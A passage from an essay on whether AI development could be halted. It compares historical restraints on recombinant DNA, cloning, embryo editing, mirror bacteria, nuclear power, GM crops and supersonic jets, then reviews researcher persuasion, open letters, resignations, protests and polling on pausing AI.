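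Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might accept such losses, but the strike would still have to lower the total risk. In the risk model used earlier, safety research reduces the danger by 5 per cent of its current level each year. If the danger is 20 per cent, a strike that delays superintelligence by one year lowers it by one percentage point. A strike on a nuclear power could easily raise the chance of nuclear war by more than that. Striking a small state without nuclear weapons carries far less risk, but there is also far less need to do it, because a country that cannot make its own chips is already vulnerable to an embargo.

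## Scientific moratoria and protest movements

Scientists and protesters have also held back technologies, sometimes before any government took an interest. Their record matters to containment because a halt on AI would need public support in the countries that adopt it, and some advocates hope that researchers will stop voluntarily. The scientists' agreements are fairly easy to judge because their terms were explicit and people either kept or broke them. The effect of protest is much harder to judge because most of the projects that protesters fought also had financial trouble.

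### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, which they called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had combined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours with bacterial genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories, and Berg put off further work with it. But according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, other scientists who planned to do the same experiment were soon asking for the materials.

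Berg then sought a general agreement. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first type gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The second linked the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that the risk was only potential and that they had few data with which to judge it.

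Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules, ending the general pause after seven months. Some of the work waited two years, until the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. The rules required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for riskier experiments. At the middle of three levels of biological containment, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

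Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA research but passed none. The NIH could enforce its rules without a law because it funded the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money. It relaxed the rules within a few years, as experience showed the dangers were minimal. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented harm to public health.

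Scientists had a strong reason to accept a short pause, because they wanted the research to continue and feared that outsiders would otherwise write the rules. Little money was at stake at first, although *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes commercial hopes growing alongside the worries about safety. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause. In early 1977, a San Francisco laboratory racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the product and repeated the work with approved material, but the episode suggests that competition can quickly strain a voluntary rule.

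Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar model would work again for disputes such as those over stem cells or genetically modified food. In 1975 scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before opposition became entrenched. Later disputes involved economic self-interest and moral conflicts that a conference could not resolve. Economic self-interest is also strong in frontier AI. The recombinant DNA pause is a good precedent for a short pause among researchers who expect to resume, but it is weak evidence about a halt lasting decades.

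### Human cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it either. Dozens of countries later made it a crime. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, although a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have created one.

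Governments have restrained human reproductive cloning without a worldwide treaty. Talks at the United Nations failed because some states wanted to ban all human cloning and others wanted to allow cloned embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, which 84 states supported and 34 opposed. Research therefore continued, and American scientists obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, while a Chinese team produced two cloned monkeys in 2018. The technique has improved greatly since 1997, so the restraint now depends more on people not wanting to clone a human.

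Grace says that human cloning is economically valuable and that pursuing it would make a country more competitive. That seems doubtful over any period a government plans for, since a cloned scientist would take twenty-five years to train and might choose another career. Most infertile couples have other treatments. Cloning was also repugnant to most people and dangerous, as Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts. No company could have made much money by breaking the ban.

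### Edited embryos and the breach of 2018

Gene editing was a more tempting technology, since it might prevent inherited disease. CRISPR, which appeared in 2012, made it cheap to change a chosen stretch of DNA, and a change made in an embryo would pass to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, convened by the American, British and Chinese academies, declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. They said laboratory research on embryos could continue.

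The agreement held for just under three years. In November 2018 journalists discovered that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and he then announced the birth of twin girls. A third child followed in 2019. The fathers had HIV, but an established method of washing sperm protects children from infection, so the girls ran the risks of editing for very little benefit. Several American scientists had known something of his plans and none raised the alarm publicly, which is further evidence against relying on whistleblowers.

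China had guidelines against what He Jiankui did but no criminal law specifically against it. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. In a 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on the subject prohibited the practice, a few of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but the health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, and several professional societies had called for a ten-year moratorium.

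The number of people able to break a norm matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 clinics could edit an embryo and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)^1000 ≈ 18% a year

which means a breach about every five or six years, even though almost every clinic obeys. If only ten clinics had the skill, the chance would be 0.2 per cent a year. Like the chemical weapons ban, the norm on edited embryos survived its breach because the harm was limited, in this case to three children, and the scandal probably strengthened it.

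### Mirror bacteria

The effort to prevent mirror life is the closest scientific parallel to a halt on AI, because its supporters want to stop something catastrophic before anyone has built it. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. Life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems and natural predators evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria and might miss a mirror one, which could then spread through people, animals, plants and the wider environment. Most antibiotics would not work on it.

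In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they included two Nobel laureates and that their technical report ran to 299 pages. These scientists were the people best able to build a mirror organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several had regarded one as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the signatories believe that no researcher is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

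The scientists who gave up making mirror bacteria lost less than it may seem. The bacteria would mainly be useful for making mirror-image molecules, which work as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. WHO thinks chemists could probably produce enough of these molecules without the bacteria. This substitute would provide most of the value of the dangerous bacteria, but superintelligence has no comparable substitute.

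Funders and governments have begun to turn the scientists' position into rules. ECOticias reports that two American foundations have refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms and that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium. In July 2026, the US *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal agencies may not fund (United States Government, 2026). Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

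The policy leaves a large gap, as its drafters acknowledge in a footnote, because only a new law could stop all American organisations, including privately funded ones, from doing such research. Institutions that take no federal funds are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Designing organisms only on a computer remains legal unless foreign groups of concern take part. As of September, no government had banned mirror-life research by law, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether governments should.

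Disagreement is greatest over the earlier steps toward mirror life. Some scientists want to forbid making a mirror ribosome, the part of the cell that would build mirror proteins, because it would bring a living organism much closer. But useful research also brings mirror life closer. Sebastian Oehm, a synthetic biologist quoted in Roberts's *Mirror Microbes*, says that much of the enabling technology exists for other reasons and will gradually make mirror life easier to create. BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to build it was growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would begin with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and thinks that regulating the key enabling technologies needs more discussion. The MIRI draft faces the same difficulty with AI research that serves both medicine and superintelligence.

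WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, suggests ten to thirty years. The RAND Corporation, in a strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argues for using this time to start working with China now, because it might be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeds. RAND also warns that some scientists may reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk. The moratorium is only two years old and nobody could yet have broken it, so its success is mostly evidence that experts can agree early when they have little to lose.

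### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them. The dates do not fit well with the claim, common on both sides of the nuclear debate, that the anti-nuclear movement was responsible. Orders fell from about 40 in 1973 to 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978. Police arrested 1,414 people at the best-known occupation, at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in the spring of 1977. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

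The main reason was that they no longer needed the plants. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the oil crisis of 1973, but grew by 3 per cent or less afterwards. Interest rates rose at the same time, and reactors cost far more than their builders had promised. Korzekwa's estimate that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive is probably too simple. A 2020 study led by Philip Eash-Gates attributed most of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and site supervision, which reflect poor management as well as regulation.

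The effects of protest and cost are hard to separate completely, because opponents could make a plant more expensive by delaying it. In 1971 campaigners against the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the federal regulator to review environmental effects properly, which slowed licensing across the country. A utility that has borrowed $1 billion at 10 per cent interest owes $1.33 billion after three years of delay, before it has sold any electricity. Seabrook's owner cancelled one of the plant's two reactors and went bankrupt before the other opened.

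Opponents of nuclear plants did best where an official body could refuse consent. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and was ready to run. Federal rules introduced after Three Mile Island required an evacuation plan, but the county and the state refused to take part in one. The plant never produced power commercially, and the utility sold it to the state for a dollar. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, police arrested about 1,900 protesters in 1981, but no authority refused consent and the reactors still run.

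Scholars disagree about how much the anti-nuclear movement mattered. James Jasper compared the United States, France and Sweden and found that their movements were quite similar in the early 1970s, but their policies later diverged. He attributed the divergence mainly to struggles among officials and politicians. Herbert Kitschelt, who also included West Germany, thought protest had more effect where opponents could influence decisions through courts, parties or regulators, and where the state had difficulty carrying out its plans. France also had large protests, one of them fatal, but still built more than fifty reactors.

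More recent projects suggest that cost was the main reason reactors were cancelled. The two reactors completed at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 met little organised protest, yet they cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The protest movement of the 1970s added to a struggling industry's problems and stopped a few plants outright, but most of the cancelled reactors would probably have been cancelled anyway.

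### Nuclear power in Germany

Protest had a larger effect in Germany, although it took much longer. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the reactor was never built. The West German government had planned for 45 to 50 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, but the country had roughly a third of that by then. Slower growth in demand explains some of the shortfall there too. Other plants went ahead despite very large demonstrations, and the last new reactor opened in 1989.

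The movement's more lasting achievement was a political party, the Greens, which anti-nuclear campaigners helped to found. The Greens entered the federal government in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out with the utilities. A later government under Angela Merkel postponed the closures in 2010. The accident at Fukushima in Japan happened in March 2011, two weeks before an election in the state of Baden-Württemberg. The Greens finished second there but led the state's new coalition government. Merkel shut eight of the seventeen reactors almost at once and set dates for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

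Fukushima led Germany to give up its reactors because decades of campaigning had left an anti-nuclear party, a sceptical public and a phase-out law that Merkel had only recently loosened. The accident alone cannot explain the decision, since France, Britain and the United States saw the same news and kept their reactors. Nor can cost, because Germany's reactors were already built and made cheap electricity. Still, the protesters had needed almost fifty years, and other countries went on building reactors.

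### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The clearest success for a protest movement is probably Europe's rejection of genetically modified (GM) crops. Two British supermarkets began selling GM tomato paste in 1996 without trouble. But that year the British government admitted that eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease had probably killed people, and trust in official assurances about food collapsed. A few months later, American soya that included a GM variety arrived. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, newspapers wrote of "Frankenstein food", and by 1999 the big British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products.

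Governments followed the shops. From October 1998 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops, without any formal decision, and approved none until 2004. The World Trade Organization later ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. The ruling changed little on farms, and in 2015 nineteen of the 28 member states opted out of growing GM crops in all or part of their territory. In 2017 European farmers grew about 130,000 hectares of them, nearly all in Spain, which was less than 0.1 per cent of the world total of about 190 million hectares.

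American farmers adopted the same crops from the same companies almost completely, so neither price nor technical failure can explain the difference. But commercial conditions also helped the protesters. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argue that European chemical companies had reason to welcome the restrictions, because GM crops threatened their pesticide sales. The early crops saved farmers money but tasted no better than conventional ones, so supermarkets lost little by dropping them.

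The restriction also left a large gap, because Europe continued to import about 30 million tonnes of soya products a year, mostly GM, for animal feed. The movement kept GM crops out of European fields and GM ingredients off food labels, but seed companies went on developing the technology for customers elsewhere.

### Supersonic airliners in the United States

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner. The government agreed to pay most of the development cost, and Boeing won the contract. The problem was the sonic boom. In 1964 the government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City 1,253 times in six months, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could never learn to live with the noise. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and placed advertisements asking people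 to write to Congress.

Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner in March 1971. The Senate vote was 51 to 46 and would have gone the other way if three senators had switched sides, so the campaign against the plane may well have been decisive. Economists had also attacked the subsidy, including Paul Samuelson and Milton Friedman, who usually disagreed about policy. The Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it in June 2025.

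Shurcliff's campaign against the American supersonic airliner probably ended the project sooner and more cheaply than the market would have. Britain and France kept paying for their own, Concorde, and airlines took options on about seventy. After oil prices rose and the United States restricted its routes, only fourteen entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines. The larger, heavier American aircraft would very likely have lost money too.

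### The harm done by restriction

Restricting a technology can cause deaths if its replacement is more dangerous. In a 2019 study of Germany's nuclear phase-out, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated from a model that mostly coal plants had replaced the closed reactors, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from those deaths. Another 2019 study, by Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato, estimated that Germany and Japan could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power.

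The figures for reactors that nobody built are much less certain. One gigawatt of nuclear capacity running 80 per cent of the time produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year. A well-known 2007 estimate for Europe put deaths from coal, through accidents and air pollution, at about 25 per terawatt-hour, so a coal plant in the reactor's place would kill roughly 170 people a year. Peter Lang (2017) extended the rapid growth of the 1960s forward and concluded that the world could have avoided up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015 if it had kept building. That assumes builders could have kept up the pace and that somebody would have bought the power, which the American orders of the mid-1970s make hard to believe. If utilities cancelled most of the American reactors because demand was falling and costs were rising, protesters can't be blamed for most of those deaths.

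Opposition to GM crops did most of its harm outside Europe. A 2014 review by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent on average, with larger gains in poor countries. Also in 2014, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that delays to Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, had deprived people in India of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade. Golden Rice also had technical problems, so campaigners are responsible for only part of the delay. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a famine, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

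Badly drawn boundaries cause more ordinary harm. Huxiu reports that the American government suspended 40 research projects in 2025 because they might make a pathogen more dangerous, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. They were still suspended in September 2026. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of risky research, thinks the new policy could be too loose or too strict in practice.

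The recombinant DNA pause was a reasonable precaution even though the danger turned out to be imaginary, because it delayed biologists by only seven months to two years. The nuclear closures did more harm because they lasted for decades and coal was the alternative. A halt on AI would also last for decades, but people would go on using existing AI, which does much less harm than burning coal. The main harm would be delayed medical and economic benefits.

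### Which conditions AI shares

The table answers the six questions asked of the treaties for each of these cases.

| Case | Wanted? | Who could do it | Violations visible? | Substitute? | Earlier harm? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Strongly, by biologists | A small number of laboratories | When published | None | None | Colleagues and the NIH |
| Human cloning | Weakly | A few specialists | Once someone announces a birth | Other fertility treatment | Failures in animals | National laws |
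| Edited embryos | Weakly, but growing | Many clinics | Once someone announces a birth | Embryo screening, usually | None before 2018 | National laws |
| Mirror bacteria | Hardly | Nobody yet | Hardly | Chemical synthesis | None | Funders |
| Nuclear power, US and Germany | Strongly, then less | Utilities | Yes | Coal and gas | Reactor accidents | Regulators, courts, parliaments |
| GM crops, Europe | By farmers and seed companies | Seed companies | Yes, by testing | Conventional crops | None proven | Governments and supermarkets |
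| Supersonic airliner, US | Moderately | One subsidised company | Yes, audibly | Ordinary jets | Noise and broken windows | Congress |

Weak commercial demand is the most common condition in the cases where restraint lasted. Nobody stood to earn much from a cloned child or a mirror bacterium, American utilities had stopped wanting reactors, and the supersonic airliner needed a subsidy. Where demand was strong, as with recombinant DNA, the pause was short and the work was then allowed to proceed. Germany did close profitable reactors, but it could buy electricity from other sources. Frontier AI does not meet this condition, because commercial demand for it is very strong.

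Restraint is also easier when a technology has few practitioners, and AI fares better on this condition. About 5,000 technical staff work at the leading companies, and only a handful of firms can afford the largest training runs. But in 1974 the leading biologists asked for the pause themselves and shared a funder, the NIH, whereas AI researchers work for rival companies whose investors expect the next model. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists public aversion and control by a single strong institution among the features that made past restraint easier, and thinks AI mostly lacks both.

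Much of the opposition to cloning and gene-edited babies came from revulsion, which people felt even if they had never studied the risks. Many people dislike or fear AI, but hundreds of millions use it. Disgust might be easier to arouse at superintelligence than at chatbots, because nobody depends on superintelligence yet. But the companies trying to build it also make the chatbots, using much the same methods.

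Licensing requirements gave protesters a way to block projects. The Shoreham plant needed an evacuation plan and a GM seed needed approval from European governments, so opponents could succeed by persuading officials to refuse or simply not act. An American company doesn't need anyone's permission to train a model. A licensing law could create a similar veto without settling the whole dispute about a halt, so it may be more useful to the movement than its modest wording makes it seem.

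Like nuclear plants, data centres are large, local projects that need permits and power. Residents can delay or block one, and delay costs the developer money, as it did the utilities. But a reactor has to be fairly near its customers, while a company can train a model almost anywhere with electricity and a good connection. Blocking a data centre in Virginia may only move the project to Texas or the Gulf.

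## Persuading researchers and the public to stop AI development

In 1974, the biologists who most wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments paused them. In April 2022, lc suggested trying something similar in AI by persuading leading researchers to leave the work or redirect their organisations. If only a few people could advance the frontier, persuading some of them might noticeably delay progress. Campaigners have since tried to win over the public as well, but have found it much easier to convince people of the danger than to get anyone to stop developing AI.

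### lc's proposal

lc thought that people who had devoted their lives to preventing a catastrophe made too little effort to reach the researchers they believed were causing it, and wanted somebody to found an institution to do so. It could talk to researchers more than once, test which approaches worked and help those who quit to find other careers. It would approach only people already working on advanced AI, so it was unlikely to inspire newcomers to build it.

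lc had tried the idea once, on EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that built large language models like OpenAI's and gave them away. lc joined the group's online chat and argued politely with a few members for about an hour. Some admitted that publishing a recent technical post had been a mistake, and some that they had a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing clever work, however dangerous. Soon afterwards the group began using its models for alignment research. lc didn't know whether the conversation had any lasting effect, and the group had already hinted at this change, so it might have happened anyway.

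The members already agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which surprised lc, but they had learned not to think of themselves as doing harm. This was an early sign of trouble for the proposal, because explaining the danger can have only a limited effect on people who already accept it.

### The objections and lc's replies

Several readers objected that others would replace the researchers who left. One pointed out that Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas many people in neighbouring fields could retrain for AI. lc replied that very few people could do productive work at the frontier, and that this shortage already made second-tier laboratories about ten times less effective than DeepMind. lc also saw little commercial demand for the research, since shareholders gained almost nothing from published papers. lc therefore thought that funding depended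 on executives' enthusiasm, which might fade if enough scientists left on ethical grounds.

lc was unusually clear about when this reply would fail. If few secrets were left, or if everyone knew that $1–10 billion would buy artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at most mental work), delaying tactics probably wouldn't work.

Another reader worried that the researchers most open to persuasion are those who already care about safety, and that their departure would leave the work to people who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are careful, and that a campaign persuades 150 to quit, 120 of them careful. The company loses 15 per cent of its researchers, but the careful share falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. lc did not want anyone who was genuinely working on alignment to leave, but thought the others' good intentions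 mattered little if their work brought the danger closer. lc compared the objection to an argument for leaving nuclear scientists in Iran as a check on more radical colleagues, and added that someone who was persuaded but stayed could still push the organisation towards safety.

Some readers expected confrontation to backfire. A researcher whom activists accuse of hastening the apocalypse will probably dismiss the next person who raises the subject, even if that person has better arguments. One reader warned that most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI were less sympathetic than EleutherAI's members. lc agreed that each group would need a different approach, but suggested that people get really angry only at ideas they suspect are true. People also get angry when somebody insults them, so this is a poor guide for a campaigner.

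lc had no real answer to an objection about governments. In an emergency, officials turn to the experts they already trust and may accept drastic advice, as they did with the covid lockdowns. An expert with a history of stirring up protest might not be in the room. lc said only that lobbying governments was a different project from persuading researchers. But another reader had opposed calls for a ban for years, for fear of antagonising the industry, and had since changed sides. That reader's median date for artificial general intelligence had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left too little time to build up influence quietly.

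### What has changed since 2022

lc's view of commercial demand was out of date within eight months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI research soon became one of the most valuable activities in the world. Anthropic sold shares to the public in late 2026, and Africanews' *US* (2026) reports that the offering captivated investors despite warnings of a technology bubble. Companies no longer depend on a few enthusiastic executives to pay for the work.

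The condition lc set for failure has also more or less come true. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres, fifty times the top of lc's range. Nobody knows whether any amount of money will produce artificial general intelligence, but investors are acting as though it might.

lc had hoped to discourage laboratories from publishing their insights. This happened without any campaign. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without explaining how it had trained the model, citing competition as well as safety, and other American companies became more secretive too. Secrecy may have slowed their rivals, but by Scher and colleagues' estimate the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind in 2025.

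The belief that talent is scarce has lasted better. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, which it would hardly have done if anyone could replace them. But chips now limit progress at least as much as people do, and AI agents have begun to do some of the research. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that

rate of progress = researchers^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

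where *a* is the importance of people relative to chips. If 500 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies quit, nobody replaced them and compute stayed the same, a breakthrough that was five years away would come about five months later with *a* at 0.7, and about two months later with *a* at 0.3. If half of them quit, the delays would be about three years and 14 months. lc considered every hour of delay worth having, but even on these generous assumptions a very successful campaign would gain less time than an American pause.

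### Open letters

Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice for researchers than resigning, and many more people have done it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. It eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures. No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might not have disrupted the company much. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company in July.

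In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter, stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 people have since signed, far more than signed the pause letter. The proposed ban was also much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, though the statement did not specify who would enforce it.

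lc would probably have been most encouraged by *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. More than 1,000 researchers at leading laboratories warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. If the estimate of 5,000 technical staff is still roughly right, this is a large minority of the people lc hoped to reach. Signing did not commit them to stop work, however, and a researcher can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down while helping one company to keep up.

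### Resignations

A researcher who resigns gives up a job, so resigning is better evidence of conviction than signing a statement. But researchers have resigned for different reasons, some of which have little to do with extinction.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 because of a military contract. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he spent months campaigning inside the company against selling AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Senior policy staff never replied. A few weeks later, Google signed a deal that reportedly had even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

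Turner had placed most of his hopes in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He wanted Dean to threaten to resign, because he thought Dean's departure would be a disaster for the company. Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He had also criticised such uses of AI publicly and signed a legal brief backing Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Dean stayed, and Turner guesses he never made the threat, though he can't know what Dean said in private.

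This was close to a test of lc's strategy, though for a different cause. Turner had found a man with enormous influence who already shared much of his view, but that was not enough. Turner concludes that society cannot rely on principled people to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. His departure illustrates the objection that the most careful people leave first.

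Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September over superintelligence itself. He had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, helping to make models more capable, so he was the kind of researcher lc wanted to reach. He wrote on X that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

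Coxon's posts drew more than 115 million views within about a day. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Anthropic could easily replace one researcher, so his resignation mattered mainly because the public heard about it.

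Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was among those who agreed. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he wrote that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. He stayed at Anthropic nonetheless. Coxon's explanation is that people there understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to reach superintelligence first.

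That position is rational in Grace's game. Someone who puts the chance of destruction at 10 or even 50 per cent does better to build if a rival is certain to, but would still prefer that everyone stopped. Persuading such a person that AI is dangerous won't stop them from building unless other companies stop as well. Persuasion can even add a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, partly over safety, and started another company that builds frontier AI.

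### Protests, hunger strikes and a prison sentence

Two small groups have organised many of the protests against AI development. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign by legal means for an international pause. Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, wants a permanent worldwide ban and uses civil disobedience. PauseAI's American branch says Stop AI's founders set up their own group because PauseAI would not let them do illegal things such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors.

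In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of those founders, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Two men also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, one for a week and the other for 16 days. They asked Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. This was a shrewd demand, because meeting it would not have put DeepMind at a disadvantage. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands at the time. Hassabis said at Davos the following January that he would support a pause if everyone else joined it, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced him.

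Stop AI members also chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. A jury convicted one of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and three other offences, as CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports. Her lawyers had argued that the danger from AI made the blockade necessary, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her. The judge later dismissed one of the four charges on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Her supporters say she was the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI. The case brought Stop AI some attention, but only about twenty people came to its press conference at City Hall.

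Other groups have grown faster. Michaël Trazzi, one of the London hunger strikers, founded Stop the AI Race, which has held four demonstrations since March 2026. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists started Irreplaceable in August, and it organised a national walkout two months later. The table lists the main protests of 2026 for which news reports give a turnout.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Demand |
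|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | More than 300 | Company heads to support a pause |
| 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | An end to the AI race |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | A freeze while the public and Congress set rules |
| 14 November | About 20 cities | About 150 in San Francisco, 100 in Paris | A US–China treaty banning superintelligence |
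| Late November | London | Hundreds | A pause in advanced AI |

The September figure comes from Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), and the October figures come from KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* covers the November marches, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* covers both London marches. These crowds are far smaller than the one at the Seabrook anti-nuclear protest, but the anti-nuclear movement was already several years old by then, and the number of cities taking part in AI protests is rising.

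The demands are also becoming more varied. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners that include a nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups, and protesters at OpenAI carried signs about the water that data centres use. Outside Anthropic in November, a crowd called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, and chanted that superintelligence should be built "at a human pace". A broad coalition can put far more pressure on Congress than PauseAI could alone. But many of its members might be satisfied with protection for jobs, limits on data centres or a slower race, and would then have no reason to keep campaigning for a halt.

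### What the public thinks

Polls suggest that far more people sympathise with the protesters than join them. The answers depend heavily on the question, as the table shows for American adults.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58–61% in favour, depending on wording |
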